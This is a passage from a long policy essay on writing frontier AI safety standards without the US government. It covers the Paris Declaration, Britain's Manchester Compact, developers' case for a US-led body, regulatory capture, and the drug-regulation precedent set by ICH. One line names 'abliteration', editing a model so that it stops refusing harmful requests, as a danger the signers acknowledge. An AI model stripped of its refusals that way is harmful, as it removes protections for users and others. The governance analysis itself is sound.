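| Clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Nothing yet | Whether anyone will pass a law |
| Disclosure of a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks | Whether a developer publishes them for each model | How much detail is enough |
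| Support for independent evaluation of models | Very little | When evaluation is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use | Whether a developer can demonstrate one | What happens to copies outside the developer's control |
| Internal monitoring, attack tests and protected reporting lines | Whether a company has written them into its rules | Most of it, since developers only "recognize the importance" |
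| Sharing of information on serious incidents | Whether alerts reach other signers | Whether a new mechanism "would help" at all |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Whether each government has opened one | The date |

The shutdown clause is the developers' firmest promise because an evaluator could test it by asking a company to stop a training run and timing how long it takes. The clause also covers training and internal use, which the Call arguably misses. The clause's main gap is open-weight models, because developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The signers acknowledge a related danger, "abliteration", which means editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they do not promise to address it.

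The clause on independent evaluation is the most heavily hedged. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives a few chosen evaluators limited access could continue to do so under this wording without giving more.

Elsewhere in the Declaration, the signers make a stronger promise to comply strictly with the standards of national authorities, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". This promise depends on a national standard existing. The US government's tests of frontier models are voluntary, so the hedged clause is the one that matters at home for Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the European Union, however, the AI Act applies to their products.

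Macron said participants in the meeting had backed independent public assessments of the most advanced models, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. But the text they signed commits them only to publishing the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations.

The official versions also differ by a word. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Dutch text, the signers agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian Prime Minister's version omits verification. That version may just be an early draft, but verification is the hardest of the four to organize, and the rest of the Declaration contains no procedure for it.

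Early press reports counted six governments and ten companies, but the later Dutch list has nine of each:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** the American developers Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn.

The Canadian list also names four civil-society organizations: LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

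Only five of the 20 countries that launched the Call are on the Dutch list. Germany, Australia, Singapore and Spain are not, and neither is the European Commission. The Commission's absence matters because it enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which gives it more legal power over them than any government that signed. It may still endorse the text, and it can pursue many of the same aims under the Act. But the governments going ahead without Washington are not one fixed bloc, and France chose to host its own declaration seven weeks after not joining the Call.

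### The objection from CeSIA

Stanciuc reported that the French group CeSIA found the Declaration too weak because it has no deadlines and no risk limits shared by all signers. CeSIA is right about the text, since none of the clauses in the table has a date. The Declaration also sets no common threshold, such as a level of a model's skill in biology at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Two companies could find the same dangerous capability in their models, respond in opposite ways, and both comply with the Declaration.

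The signers argue that a shared commitment has to come first. They say they aim to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption", and Macron said he had obtained commitments from everyone on evaluation, incident alerts and responsibility. This is a reasonable answer on common limits, because experts still disagree about where the thresholds should be. Google and Meta did not sign even this text, and a stricter one might have lost some of the companies that did.

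The answer is less convincing on deadlines. The signers could have set a date for opening the repository, or for agreeing on what counts as a serious incident, without settling the hard questions about risk. A date doesn't guarantee results. The countries that met in Seoul gave themselves until early 2025 to develop proposals for shared thresholds, and the Paris summit ended without any such thresholds. But when a deadline is missed, outsiders at least know that something has gone wrong, which they can never be sure of with an open-ended promise.

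Some of the governments involved seem to share the worry. Norway, which helped start the Call, was asking the EU by early November to focus on concrete results, Teraz.sk reported. Aguirre's criticism goes further than CeSIA's. He welcomed the calls for coordination at the UN but wanted every country to require licenses for AI systems, make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and halt work on AI that improves itself.

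### The Manchester Compact

Britain has the most ambitious plan. It plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of the largest economies, to seek a global AI agreement. In September, Burnham pitched the country as an "honest broker" for the agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also argued that governments, rather than technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

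On 30 November, Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" and set out four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it. He said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

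The first three guardrails overlap heavily with the Paris Declaration, and they are principles that nobody could yet test a model against. The plan's more practical part is the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI), which will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies. This could matter a good deal to governments that signed the Call but have no one who can evaluate a frontier model. Britain is already working with Norway, one of the Call's founders. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers AI security and international governance.

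The choice of the G20 is hard to reconcile with the argument about vetoes. The G20 works by consensus, and the United States and China are both members, so either could block the Compact or weaken it. The British government may think this is an acceptable trade-off. Krasodomski (2026), who wants global guardrails, argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on them but needs both countries on board. This directly challenges the idea of going ahead without Washington.

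Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable as obstacles. Such a coalition could go ahead without the reluctant governments, but it would look much like the group that signed in Paris, and it would add another text to the many that already exist. Chan and Alden, who study technology and international relations at the London School of Economics, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split standards, and that new international mechanisms could turn out to be hollow.

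Britain has also decided to put the international agreement before its own AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This makes some sense, since Britain might have to rewrite a law that differed from everyone else's. But it means that Washington or Beijing could delay the British bill by holding up the Compact.

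## The developers' case for a US-led standard

The heads of the leading American developers also want international standards, but want Washington to lead the work. They made their case on 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, where about a dozen technology executives had lunch with President Trump and other leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

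Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with "the international democratic community", and Amodei urged G7 leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, quotes both in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He wanted an international forum to set testing standards and impartially analyze AI's capabilities and risks.

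Much of what is known about the private lunch comes from OpenAI's own briefing and CNBC's anonymous sources. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition* (2026) includes Altman among those who called for American leadership, while The Next Web names only Amodei and Hassabis. Two weeks later, Altman asked for "a US-led international forum" in the *Financial Times*.

Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to CNBC's sources. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that other leaders in the room had also agreed, but the press accounts name only Carney. The lunch ended without binding commitments. In November, Carney signed the Paris Declaration without the United States, so he evidently did not consider American leadership a condition for going ahead.

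The developers have not settled whether China should take part. At Évian, Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on a chip trade that excludes China, on access to frontier models, and on AI risks in cyberattacks and bioterrorism. PYMNTS compared this to a "NATO for AI". A month earlier, OpenAI had backed a US-led global body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

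An alliance could share models and intelligence among friendly countries, but it could not make Chinese developers follow its safety rules. A body that included China might be able to, although its members would have to agree on much more sensitive questions while trusting each other less.

### Why Washington

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published on 2 June, argued that the United States is "particularly well positioned to help shape global governance". It cited the government's classified intelligence, its experts on cyberattacks and weapons, and its secure computing facilities, which no private company and few foreign governments could replicate.

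OpenAI wants to build the international standard on an American one. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes how this would begin with states passing similar laws. Congress would then turn their common elements into a national law with CAISI at the center of testing, and the United States would use that law as the foundation for a global framework.

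In the *Financial Times*, Altman also offered other countries an incentive to join, saying the forum would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He cited aviation safety, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as models for the forum.

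This inducement works only if someone can withhold the technology. A customer refused by one developer can go to a competitor, but the US government can stop all American developers from selling abroad. That power is a good reason to want Washington in the coalition, but after the June restrictions on Anthropic, foreign governments may also see the offer as a threat. PYMNTS noted that Europe and Canada were already trying to depend less on American technology.

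On 21 September, OpenAI proposed that AI safety institutes around the world help set standards through CAISI, with a shared scale for classifying incidents (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks*). The scale would cover failures during testing as well as those after release. The evaluation network already includes most of the institutions needed for this. But CAISI no longer leads the network, and Trump's June order favored other agencies, so OpenAI was in effect asking the administration to restore a central role to an office it had just sidelined.

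OpenAI had also begun to prepare for a refusal from the government. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on 9 September that the company would work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". He still wanted Congress to pass mandatory rules, which he said the voluntary standards would complement.

In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organization that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Voluntary standards would be a poor substitute for such an organization, because a developer can slow its own work but cannot order a competitor to do the same.

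### Drezner's great powers

The political scientist Daniel Drezner made a scholarly version of the argument in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), before frontier models existed. He claimed that global rules hold only when the great economic powers, which he then counted as the United States and the European Union, agree on them. A government with a large domestic market can make foreign companies adapt to its rules, and smaller countries then have good reasons to copy them. In his account, international organizations and campaigners matter, but they cannot make up for a disagreement between the two powers.

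He expected one of four outcomes, depending on who disagrees with whom.

| Serious conflict among the great powers? | Serious conflict between them and other countries? | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Harmonized standards that most countries apply |
| No | Yes | Club standards, which the great powers write in a small body and press others to accept |
| Yes | No | Rival standards, with each power recruiting allies |
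| Yes | Yes | Sham standards, which governments sign and nobody enforces |

The rules against money laundering are a club standard. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write them, and a country on its blacklist has trouble dealing with the world's banks. The threat of blacklisting works because the largest financial centers all take part. Drezner's example of rival standards is genetically modified food, which the United States and the EU regulate quite differently.

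On this theory, a frontier safety standard written without the United States should end up as either one of several competing standards or a sham. CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Declaration has no deadlines or shared risk limits fits the second outcome.

But Drezner's theory does not quite support what the developers want. If global rules need the agreement of every great power, the EU, like the US, can block them, including a US-written standard. An updated list of great powers would probably also include China, which Amodei wanted to exclude from the chip trade.

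The theory is also mainly about rules that governments impose. In Drezner's account, companies influence global rules mostly by lobbying their own governments. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI bypassed their own government when they signed in Paris. A test method is cheaper to adopt than a ban on an ingredient, and a company may use it voluntarily. So the theory is more convincing for thresholds and required responses, which cost developers money, than for tests.

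### What developers would gain

Altman and Amodei may well be sincere in their stated concern about safety. Their companies would also benefit from a common standard in several ways, some of which depend on the US government.

The developers' simplest argument is that a US-led standard would give them one rulebook instead of many. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier safety laws, and the EU has its own. Lehane warned in July that a "patchwork" would take up engineers' time better spent on safety. Wheeler, a critic of the developers, accepts that this is a legitimate business concern. A standard written by other governments would solve only part of the problem. If the nine governments on the Dutch list of Paris signatories accepted the same evaluation report, Anthropic could write one report instead of nine, but it would still have to deal with the three state laws and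 a classified federal benchmark.

A national standard could also override stricter state laws. In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposed that Congress build on the state laws and then pre-empt them, meaning that federal law would replace state rules on the same frontier risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that Congress could cancel the state laws at once, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests meant to replace them. California's law, which is already in force, could disappear before a federal system was working.

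Other governments cannot pre-empt American state laws, so developers lose this benefit if Washington stays out. They may gain something similar abroad, since a government that expects an international agreement has a reason to postpone its own legislation, as Britain has done. But OpenAI's record does not suggest that it simply wants weaker rules. In September, it endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse.

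A developer would also like its own practice written into the standard, because it would then have little to change while its competitors paid to adapt. OpenAI has published a playbook for third-party evaluations, and it writes in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its testing with CAISI and the British institute helps lay the foundation for practices that others can standardize. Similarly, some steps in the White House accord of 29 September were things the companies already did or had promised to do, according to Rugaber and colleagues.

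Khan thinks the greatest influence comes from defining the measurements. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on benchmarks for recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build their more capable successors. The developers would also supply much of the data. "Whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous," Khan writes. This influence probably grows if Washington is absent. Britain's institute can argue with OpenAI's engineers as an equal, but many of the governments that signed the Call for Control have no such institute.

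The fourth incentive is **raising rivals' costs**, the economists' term for a rule that costs its supporters a little and their competitors a lot. Under OpenAI's blueprint, large developers would pay for a yearly audit and submit their most capable models for evaluation before release. Khan compares this to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it catches up with the leaders. The size of the effect depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays. Lehane responds that the rules should cover only a handful of rich laboratories and that OpenAI does not want to entrench incumbents.

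Open-weight developers have more to fear, because a strict duty to monitor or shut down every copy of a model would make open release almost impossible. Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". The Paris signers avoided such a duty by limiting the shutdown clause to operations within a developer's control. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which both support open models, signed. A loose rule can also favor open developers. Khan notes that incident reporting would in practice exempt them, because they cannot see what happens to their models after release.

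A standard written without the US government gives a developer much less chance of raising its rivals' costs. Amodei's proposal to exclude China from the chip trade would need American export controls. A company that accepts a voluntary standard may raise only its own costs, because its competitors can stay out.

**Customer trust and insurance** depend less on the US government. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, took part in discussions this year with executives from finance, government and technology. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that they wanted assurance that AI systems are reliable and secure, partly to satisfy their boards and regulators. They thought such assurance would give American AI a competitive advantage.

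Insurers can create a similar demand. In the 1890s, American fire insurers supported the new Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment, because faulty wiring was costing them money. Manufacturers then had a commercial reason to pass the tests even where no law required it. A bank in Frankfurt or its insurer could likewise ask for proof that a model meets the Paris signers' future standard, regardless of the White House's position. But the certificate would have to be credible, and Nguyen warns that AI companies have in many cases paid the organizations that review their models and hired away their staff.

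Developers also want **protection from liability**. When a product harms someone, a court may ask whether the company took reasonable care, and following a recognized standard is useful evidence that it did. The "legal certainty" mentioned in the Paris Declaration would help them for the same reason. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", which would protect a company from lawsuits whenever it followed the rules. Khan objects that the blueprint does not settle whether compliance would be a complete defense or only evidence of care. An American judge could consider a standard written abroad as evidence, but only American lawmakers could grant immunity from American law.

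The last incentive is **a hedge against the home government**, and it is stronger when Washington is hostile. When the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, the company could not point to a published test that the models had passed. With an agreed international standard, it could at least have argued that the restrictions were disproportionate, and allied governments could have cited the same test results in its support.

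This would not have forced the administration to change its mind, since an export control is binding whatever a foreign institute thinks. The Next Web noted that Amodei's call at Évian for American leadership came only five days after the restrictions, while his company was still negotiating over them. He may have thought common rules would make Washington more predictable.

### Influence over the text, but not over competitors

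If the US government stays out, the companies have fewer people to argue with when they draft a standard, but they lose the authority that could make competitors follow it. Altman wrote that his proposed forum could "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". A developer that delays a model for more testing takes a smaller commercial risk if its competitors have to wait too.

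The companies already have several ways to shape standards, and most of them have this limitation.

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association of competing AI developers. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members can compare methods and agree on good practice without government involvement, but the Forum cannot fine a member or block a release.

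INCITS, the American standards committee, is more open because its frontier AI project is not limited to companies. According to ANSI, the planned framework would cover the whole process of managing risks, including cyberattacks and biological threats. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, was due to moderate a session on the project in July with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. But companies would not have to follow the finished standard.

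OpenAI takes part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and it helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn international standards into specific criteria that an outside assessor can check. If assessors in different countries used the same criteria, a regulator in Tokyo could rely on a test done in London. The criteria would be useful even without the US government's involvement, because customers and foreign regulators could ask for assessment results.

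The companies can also sign a declaration directly, as three of the largest American developers did in Paris. Google and Meta did not, and no reason is publicly known. Hassabis had called for an international standards body five months earlier, so Google's absence probably doesn't mean it opposes standards in general. Google might have objected to a particular clause or preferred to wait for an American-led text, but this is speculation.

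Both companies' chief executives had signed Trump's voluntary accord in September, along with Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Elon Musk of xAI. This is some evidence that Washington can bring together competitors that Paris could not, but not that it would make them comply. Trump called the accord only "morally binding", and its text suggests that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

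Draft bills are the only channel that could produce an enforceable rule, and the developers disagree about them. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would evaluate a model before release and recommend changes, but it could not stop the release. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests. Khan compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration works. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have put forward a bipartisan discussion draft that also includes incident reporting. OpenAI has called the draft productive but has not endorsed every provision.

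### The capture objection

Critics worry that developers will write rules that mainly suit themselves. In the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. A few companies each have a lot to gain from a particular rule, while each member of the public loses too little to justify hiring a lobbyist, so mostly the companies take part. Technical subjects make this worse, because officials who cannot check a company's claims have to rely on them.

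*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, describes similar problems in private standard-setting by ISO, the IEC and the board that writes international accounting standards. Büthe and Mattli argue that such standards create winners and losers even when everyone describes the work as technical. To win, a company needs expertise and money, but it also has to learn about a proposal early and get its country to agree on one position. This depends on how well the national standards system fits the international one. European countries' centralized standards bodies fit ISO and the IEC better than the American system, in which many private organizations compete.

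American AI companies may have less power over ISO committees than some people fear. They have the expertise and the money, but they would work through a national system that Büthe and Mattli found to be at a disadvantage. That disadvantage may help explain why Hassabis wants a new American-led body. Consumer groups and small companies are in a worse position because they often cannot afford to take part.

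Wheeler accepts the developers' offer of a common standards process, but he wants governments and civil society to take part, governments to oversee it, and the results to be enforceable. He also wants standards for how the companies behave in the market, such as giving application developers fair access to models and computing power. He writes for Brookings that a process covering only technical questions will offer "the appearance of accountability but without substance".

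The usual reply is that the companies have the expertise. Few people elsewhere have trained a frontier model, and an outsider who cannot get the best performance out of one may write a test that misses a dangerous capability. Drug regulators also write safety standards together with the companies they regulate. Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable and that a good government evaluator will have to hire people from the developers.

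But this is an argument only for consulting the companies. Khan wants public bodies to publish their test methods, have independent experts validate them, and keep the final say over the text. Rules on conflicts of interest would cover staff who move between a developer and its evaluator. Since there are only about five frontier developers, she also suggests that the government could test their models itself instead of building a new industry of private assessors.

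These safeguards need a capable public body, which is the strongest reason to want CAISI involved. But American leadership would not be enough by itself. Obernolte and Trahan's draft implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have to compete with the developers for staff. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time to evaluate it.

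## How drug regulators and companies write safety standards together

For more than 35 years, drug regulators have written safety standards with the companies they regulate, and the US government took part from the start. In 1990, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Commission, Japan's health ministry and the drug industry associations of all three regions founded the International Conference on Harmonisation, according to *ICH*, a page by the German regulator BfArM. The organization is now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH).

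ICH's founders wanted to stop companies from having to test the same drug three times. In the 1980s, each region had its own rules on which studies to run, for how long and at what doses, so companies repeated studies just to meet another region's rules. The repetition delayed new medicines, used more laboratory animals and put volunteers through trials that taught doctors little. Some disagreements were small. For long-term toxicity studies in dogs, European regulators accepted six months and the FDA wanted twelve. In 1998, after experts from the three regions had reviewed cases in which longer studies found new problems, ICH settled on nine months.

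### From concept paper to national rules

An ICH guideline begins with a concept paper, a short summary of the proposal. Under the procedure in VNRAS's *Introduction to ICH Website* (2017), any ICH party or observer can suggest a topic, and some projects also need a business plan. Once ICH's governing body accepts the topic, the work goes through the five steps that LIMSWiki's *International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use* lists:

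1. A working group of experts from regulators and industry writes a draft that all of them can accept.
2. The ICH Assembly, to which all members belong, endorses the technical content. The regulators then endorse it separately as a draft guideline.
3. Each regulator publishes the draft at home and collects comments.
4. The experts revise the text and the regulators adopt it.
5. Each regulator brings the guideline into its own national or regional rules.

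According to *ICH guideline development process*, by Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy, a working group can have at most 25 members, and European regulators usually supply two of them. Companies help write the text, but only regulators decide on it at the fourth step.

The guideline on good clinical practice, E6, shows how long this takes. It covers how to run a clinical trial, including how doctors obtain a volunteer's consent, what the company has to monitor and which records it must keep for inspectors. ICH finished the first version in 1996. Twenty years later, five research organizations and more than a hundred researchers complained in an open letter that E6 burdened academic trials with too much paperwork and that ICH had not consulted the people who ran them. ICH then planned a thorough rewrite, the third revision, E6(R3).

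ICH selected the topic in June 2019. A year later, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop to hear from patients, consumers and health professionals, according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. The draft went out for public comment on 19 May 2023, as Eglovitch (2025) reports in *ICH adopts E6(R3) guideline on good clinical practices*. The FDA released it as its own draft guidance the same month. ICH adopted the final text on 6 January 2025.

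The European Union applied ICH E6(R3), the guideline on good clinical practice, from 23 July 2025, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. The FDA published it as final guidance that September, according to Sidley's *US FDA's Adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025). In June 2026, a year late, ICH adopted an annex on newer kinds of trial, such as those in which patients take part from home. The annex takes effect in the EU in January 2027.

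### What the regulators contribute

Drug companies have to submit their full data when they apply for approval, and the regulator keeps much of it confidential. The regulator therefore knows what went wrong at competing companies and can check a proposed standard against evidence that no single company has.

ICH used company files when it reconsidered the two-year rat study, a slow and expensive test of whether a drug causes cancer. For about 50 drugs, companies told regulators what they expected the study to find before they had the results. Regulators from several countries recorded their own predictions, then compared them with the results. In 2022, ICH used this evidence to let companies skip the study in some cases where existing knowledge is enough to judge the cancer risk. The companies would have had little reason to show each other these files, and an outside academic could not have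 obtained them.

Regulators also give companies a reason to follow the finished guidelines. ISPE's *ICH Quality Guidelines* explains that regulators who belong to ICH must implement its guidelines, and that non-members often take the ideas into account. In the United States, a guideline like E6 becomes FDA guidance, which isn't legally binding. A company may run its trial differently if it still meets the underlying regulations. But it then has to persuade the officials who decide whether it can sell the drug, so most companies would rather follow the guideline.

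GaBI Online's *ICH adopts Good Clinical Practice Guideline for clinical trials* (2025) describes the guideline, E6(R3), as a unified standard that helps regulators accept the same trial data. This also benefits companies, which can follow the standard in one country and use the results in another.

One drawback of the regulators' power is that each founding regulator can delay the others. In 2017, a late legal review by the European Commission delayed public consultation on a guideline ICH had been developing for three years, about changes to approved products, according to Citeline's *ICH Seeks To Resolve Impasse Over Q12 Legal Review This Week*. ICH finished the guideline in 2019.

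### Industry's influence and the cancer tests

Half of ICH's six founding members were industry associations, and the international drug industry federation, IFPMA, ran its secretariat until 2015. The federation still has more than 40 experts and alternates in over 20 ICH groups, according to IFPMA's *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*, though it attends the Assembly without a vote. The European industry association, EFPIA, which hosted the first meeting, credits itself with "strategic leadership" on good clinical practice and other topics.

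The theory of capture would predict influence of this kind, but the influence does not prove that the standards became worse. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed looked for evidence of worse standards in two studies of ICH's work in the 1990s, published in 2002 and 2003. They argued that regulators and large companies had used the language of scientific progress to justify looser safety testing. Cancer testing was one of their main examples.

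ICH made three changes to cancer testing. The FDA had generally required cancer studies for drugs that patients would take for three months or more, and ICH raised the threshold to six months, which Europe and Japan already used. Companies had usually run two long studies, one in rats and one in mice, and ICH let them replace the second with a shorter test, for example in genetically modified mice. For many drugs, companies could stop raising the dose once the animals' exposure reached 25 times that of patients, even if the animals could have tolerated more.

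ICH's defenders have an answer to each criticism. Few drugs are taken for three months but never for six. Long mouse studies often produced tumors that had little relevance to people, and the studies seldom changed a regulator's decision. A dose far higher than any patient receives may cause cancer through a mechanism that does not occur at normal doses.

Abraham and Reed's claim about the order of events is better supported. ICH accepted the shorter tests before scientists had finished checking how well the tests predicted cancer, whereas for the two-year rat study it collected the evidence first. Abraham and Reed showed that requirements fell, but not that more patients developed cancer as a result. That would be very hard to establish either way, because a drug-induced cancer may appear decades later and look like any other.

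Patients and poorer countries had little say in the standards, whether the standards fell or only became more efficient. Rich countries ran ICH for its first 25 years, even though a generic drug maker in India had to meet its guidelines to export to those countries. In October 2015, ICH became a nonprofit association under Swiss law (ICH, 2021) and opened its membership to other regulators. Nigeria and South Africa became members in November 2025, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2025). By June 2026, ICH had 25 members and 43 observers.

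The reform widened participation more than it shifted power. The founding regulators and industry associations kept permanent seats on the Management Committee, which prepares the Assembly's decisions. A regulator that joins now can influence the next guideline, but others wrote the dozens already in place.

### The US exit from the World Health Organization

The United States has never left ICH, so nobody knows how ICH would work without it. The nearest comparison is the World Health Organization (WHO), which the United States left on 22 January 2026. The US health department's announcement, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (HHS, 2026), gives the reasons as WHO's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic, its failure to reform and the political influence of its member states. The US government stopped funding WHO, withdrew its staff and said it would deal with WHO only as far as the withdrawal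 required.

Some of WHO's drug standards, unlike ICH's, are physical objects. Vaccines, clotting factors and other medicines made from living material vary between batches, so laboratories cannot judge their strength by weight alone. They compare each batch with a reference sample, which often has an assigned value in International Units. WHO's *Providing International biological reference standards* describes how a partner laboratory coordinates the testing of a new sample and a WHO expert committee, which has existed since 1947, recommends whether to establish it as a standard.

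This work continued after the American exit. Much of the necessary expertise was already outside the United States, and in April 2025 Britain had renewed its role as a WHO partner for this work for four years. In April 2026, the committee established 12 new or replacement standards from the British regulator's laboratory alone, including samples for testing polio vaccines, according to NIBSC's *New standards established at WHO Expert Committee on Biological Standardisation April meeting* (2026). The committee met again in October.

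WHO's *RPQ annual report 2025* records the loss of 35 experienced staff from the department that handles medicines regulation. Health Policy Watch's *Operational risks amidst WHO cuts* reports that delegates to the World Health Assembly heard that cuts would reach nearly a quarter of WHO's total staff by mid-2026. The United States had recently provided more than $680 million a year, so its departure from WHO is probably the largest single cause, although other donors have also cut their contributions. The staff shortage may not affect standards for some years, until an old reference sample runs out and nobody has prepared the next.

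WHO's prequalification program, which helps UN agencies and poorer countries choose reliable medicines, also relies on assessments by strong national regulators, as GHTC's *At risk of retreat* explains. WHO formally recognized the FDA as a reference authority in 2024. Although the United States has left WHO, other countries can still consult the FDA's reviews.

American scientists also continued some work with WHO. In February 2026, staff from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took part online in the WHO meeting that recommends strains for the next flu vaccine. The health department told NPR that they would provide only technical expertise and data, and that the position on withdrawal had not changed (*Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table*, 2026). Their participation was more contact than the January announcement had allowed for. Flu viruses circulate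 everywhere, and American vaccine makers also need the information from the meeting.

### The FDA in ICH after the exit

The FDA stayed in ICH when the United States left the WHO. In November 2025, two months before the exit took effect, ICH members elected the FDA's Theresa Mullin vice-chair of the Management Committee for two years. After the exit, the FDA adopted another ICH guideline, on the use of computer models in drug development, according to Van Leuven's *Global Regulatory Updates on Clinical Trials (June 2026)*. ICH continues to finish guidelines, and on 26 November 2026 it published one on how companies test a drug's shelf life, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026).

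FDA officials defend this cooperation in terms the White House could accept. In a May speech, *Remarks for Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS) Annual Meeting Plenary*, FDA associate commissioner Abdoo (2026) presented E6(R3) as a global foundation for trials and said that relying on other regulators' work "is not a retreat from sovereign decision-making". ICH cannot approve or ban a drug, and the FDA decides how to apply each guideline. American companies also save money when foreign regulators accept their data.

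In early 2025, a communications freeze briefly stopped FDA staff from taking part in several international standards groups. Citeline's *US FDA's Absence Raises Concerns About International Standards Development* warned that American companies could have trouble selling abroad if standards diverged. Henrik Johanning, a consultant, told PharmTech in *US Withdrawal From WHO Creates New Pharma Logistics Vulnerabilities* (2026) that he expects most companies to keep following FDA, European and ICH requirements for now, but that reduced American engagement could weaken harmonization over time.

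### Lessons for frontier AI

The history of drug regulation supports continuing to write technical standards when the United States rejects a political body. The Trump administration left WHO but stayed in ICH, much as it refused to sign the Paris Declaration but stayed in the AI evaluation network. In both cases it stayed in the arrangement that lets each government decide what to do with the text. A group that wants the United States to take part, or to return later, has a reason to keep its test methods separate from its declarations.

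ICH's division of labor could also be useful for AI standards, with developers helping to draft them and governments alone deciding whether to adopt them. The Paris signers left open who would approve their common standards.

But ICH guidelines work mainly because, in nearly every country, a company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new drug. In the United States, it also has to file an application with the FDA and normally wait 30 days before giving the drug to its first volunteers. AI developers need no such approval to release a frontier model or use it internally.

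The ICH precedent is a limited guide to AI safety standards written without the United States. If the FDA left ICH, European and Japanese regulators could still refuse an American drug whose maker had ignored E6. The governments that signed in Paris mostly lack that power over AI models. Their institutes also depend on what developers agree to share, while drug companies must submit their data to get approval.

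The process is also slow. E6(R3) took five and a half years from selection to adoption. An AI guideline on the same timetable would have started a year before OpenAI released GPT-3 and appeared more than two years after ChatGPT. ICH tried to make future changes easier by putting the lasting principles in one document and the details in annexes, but the second annex still came out 17 months after the first. An AI standard could similarly define the risk and the required response in a main text and leave the tests to an annex that experts update often.

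## Can good AI safety standards be written without the US government?

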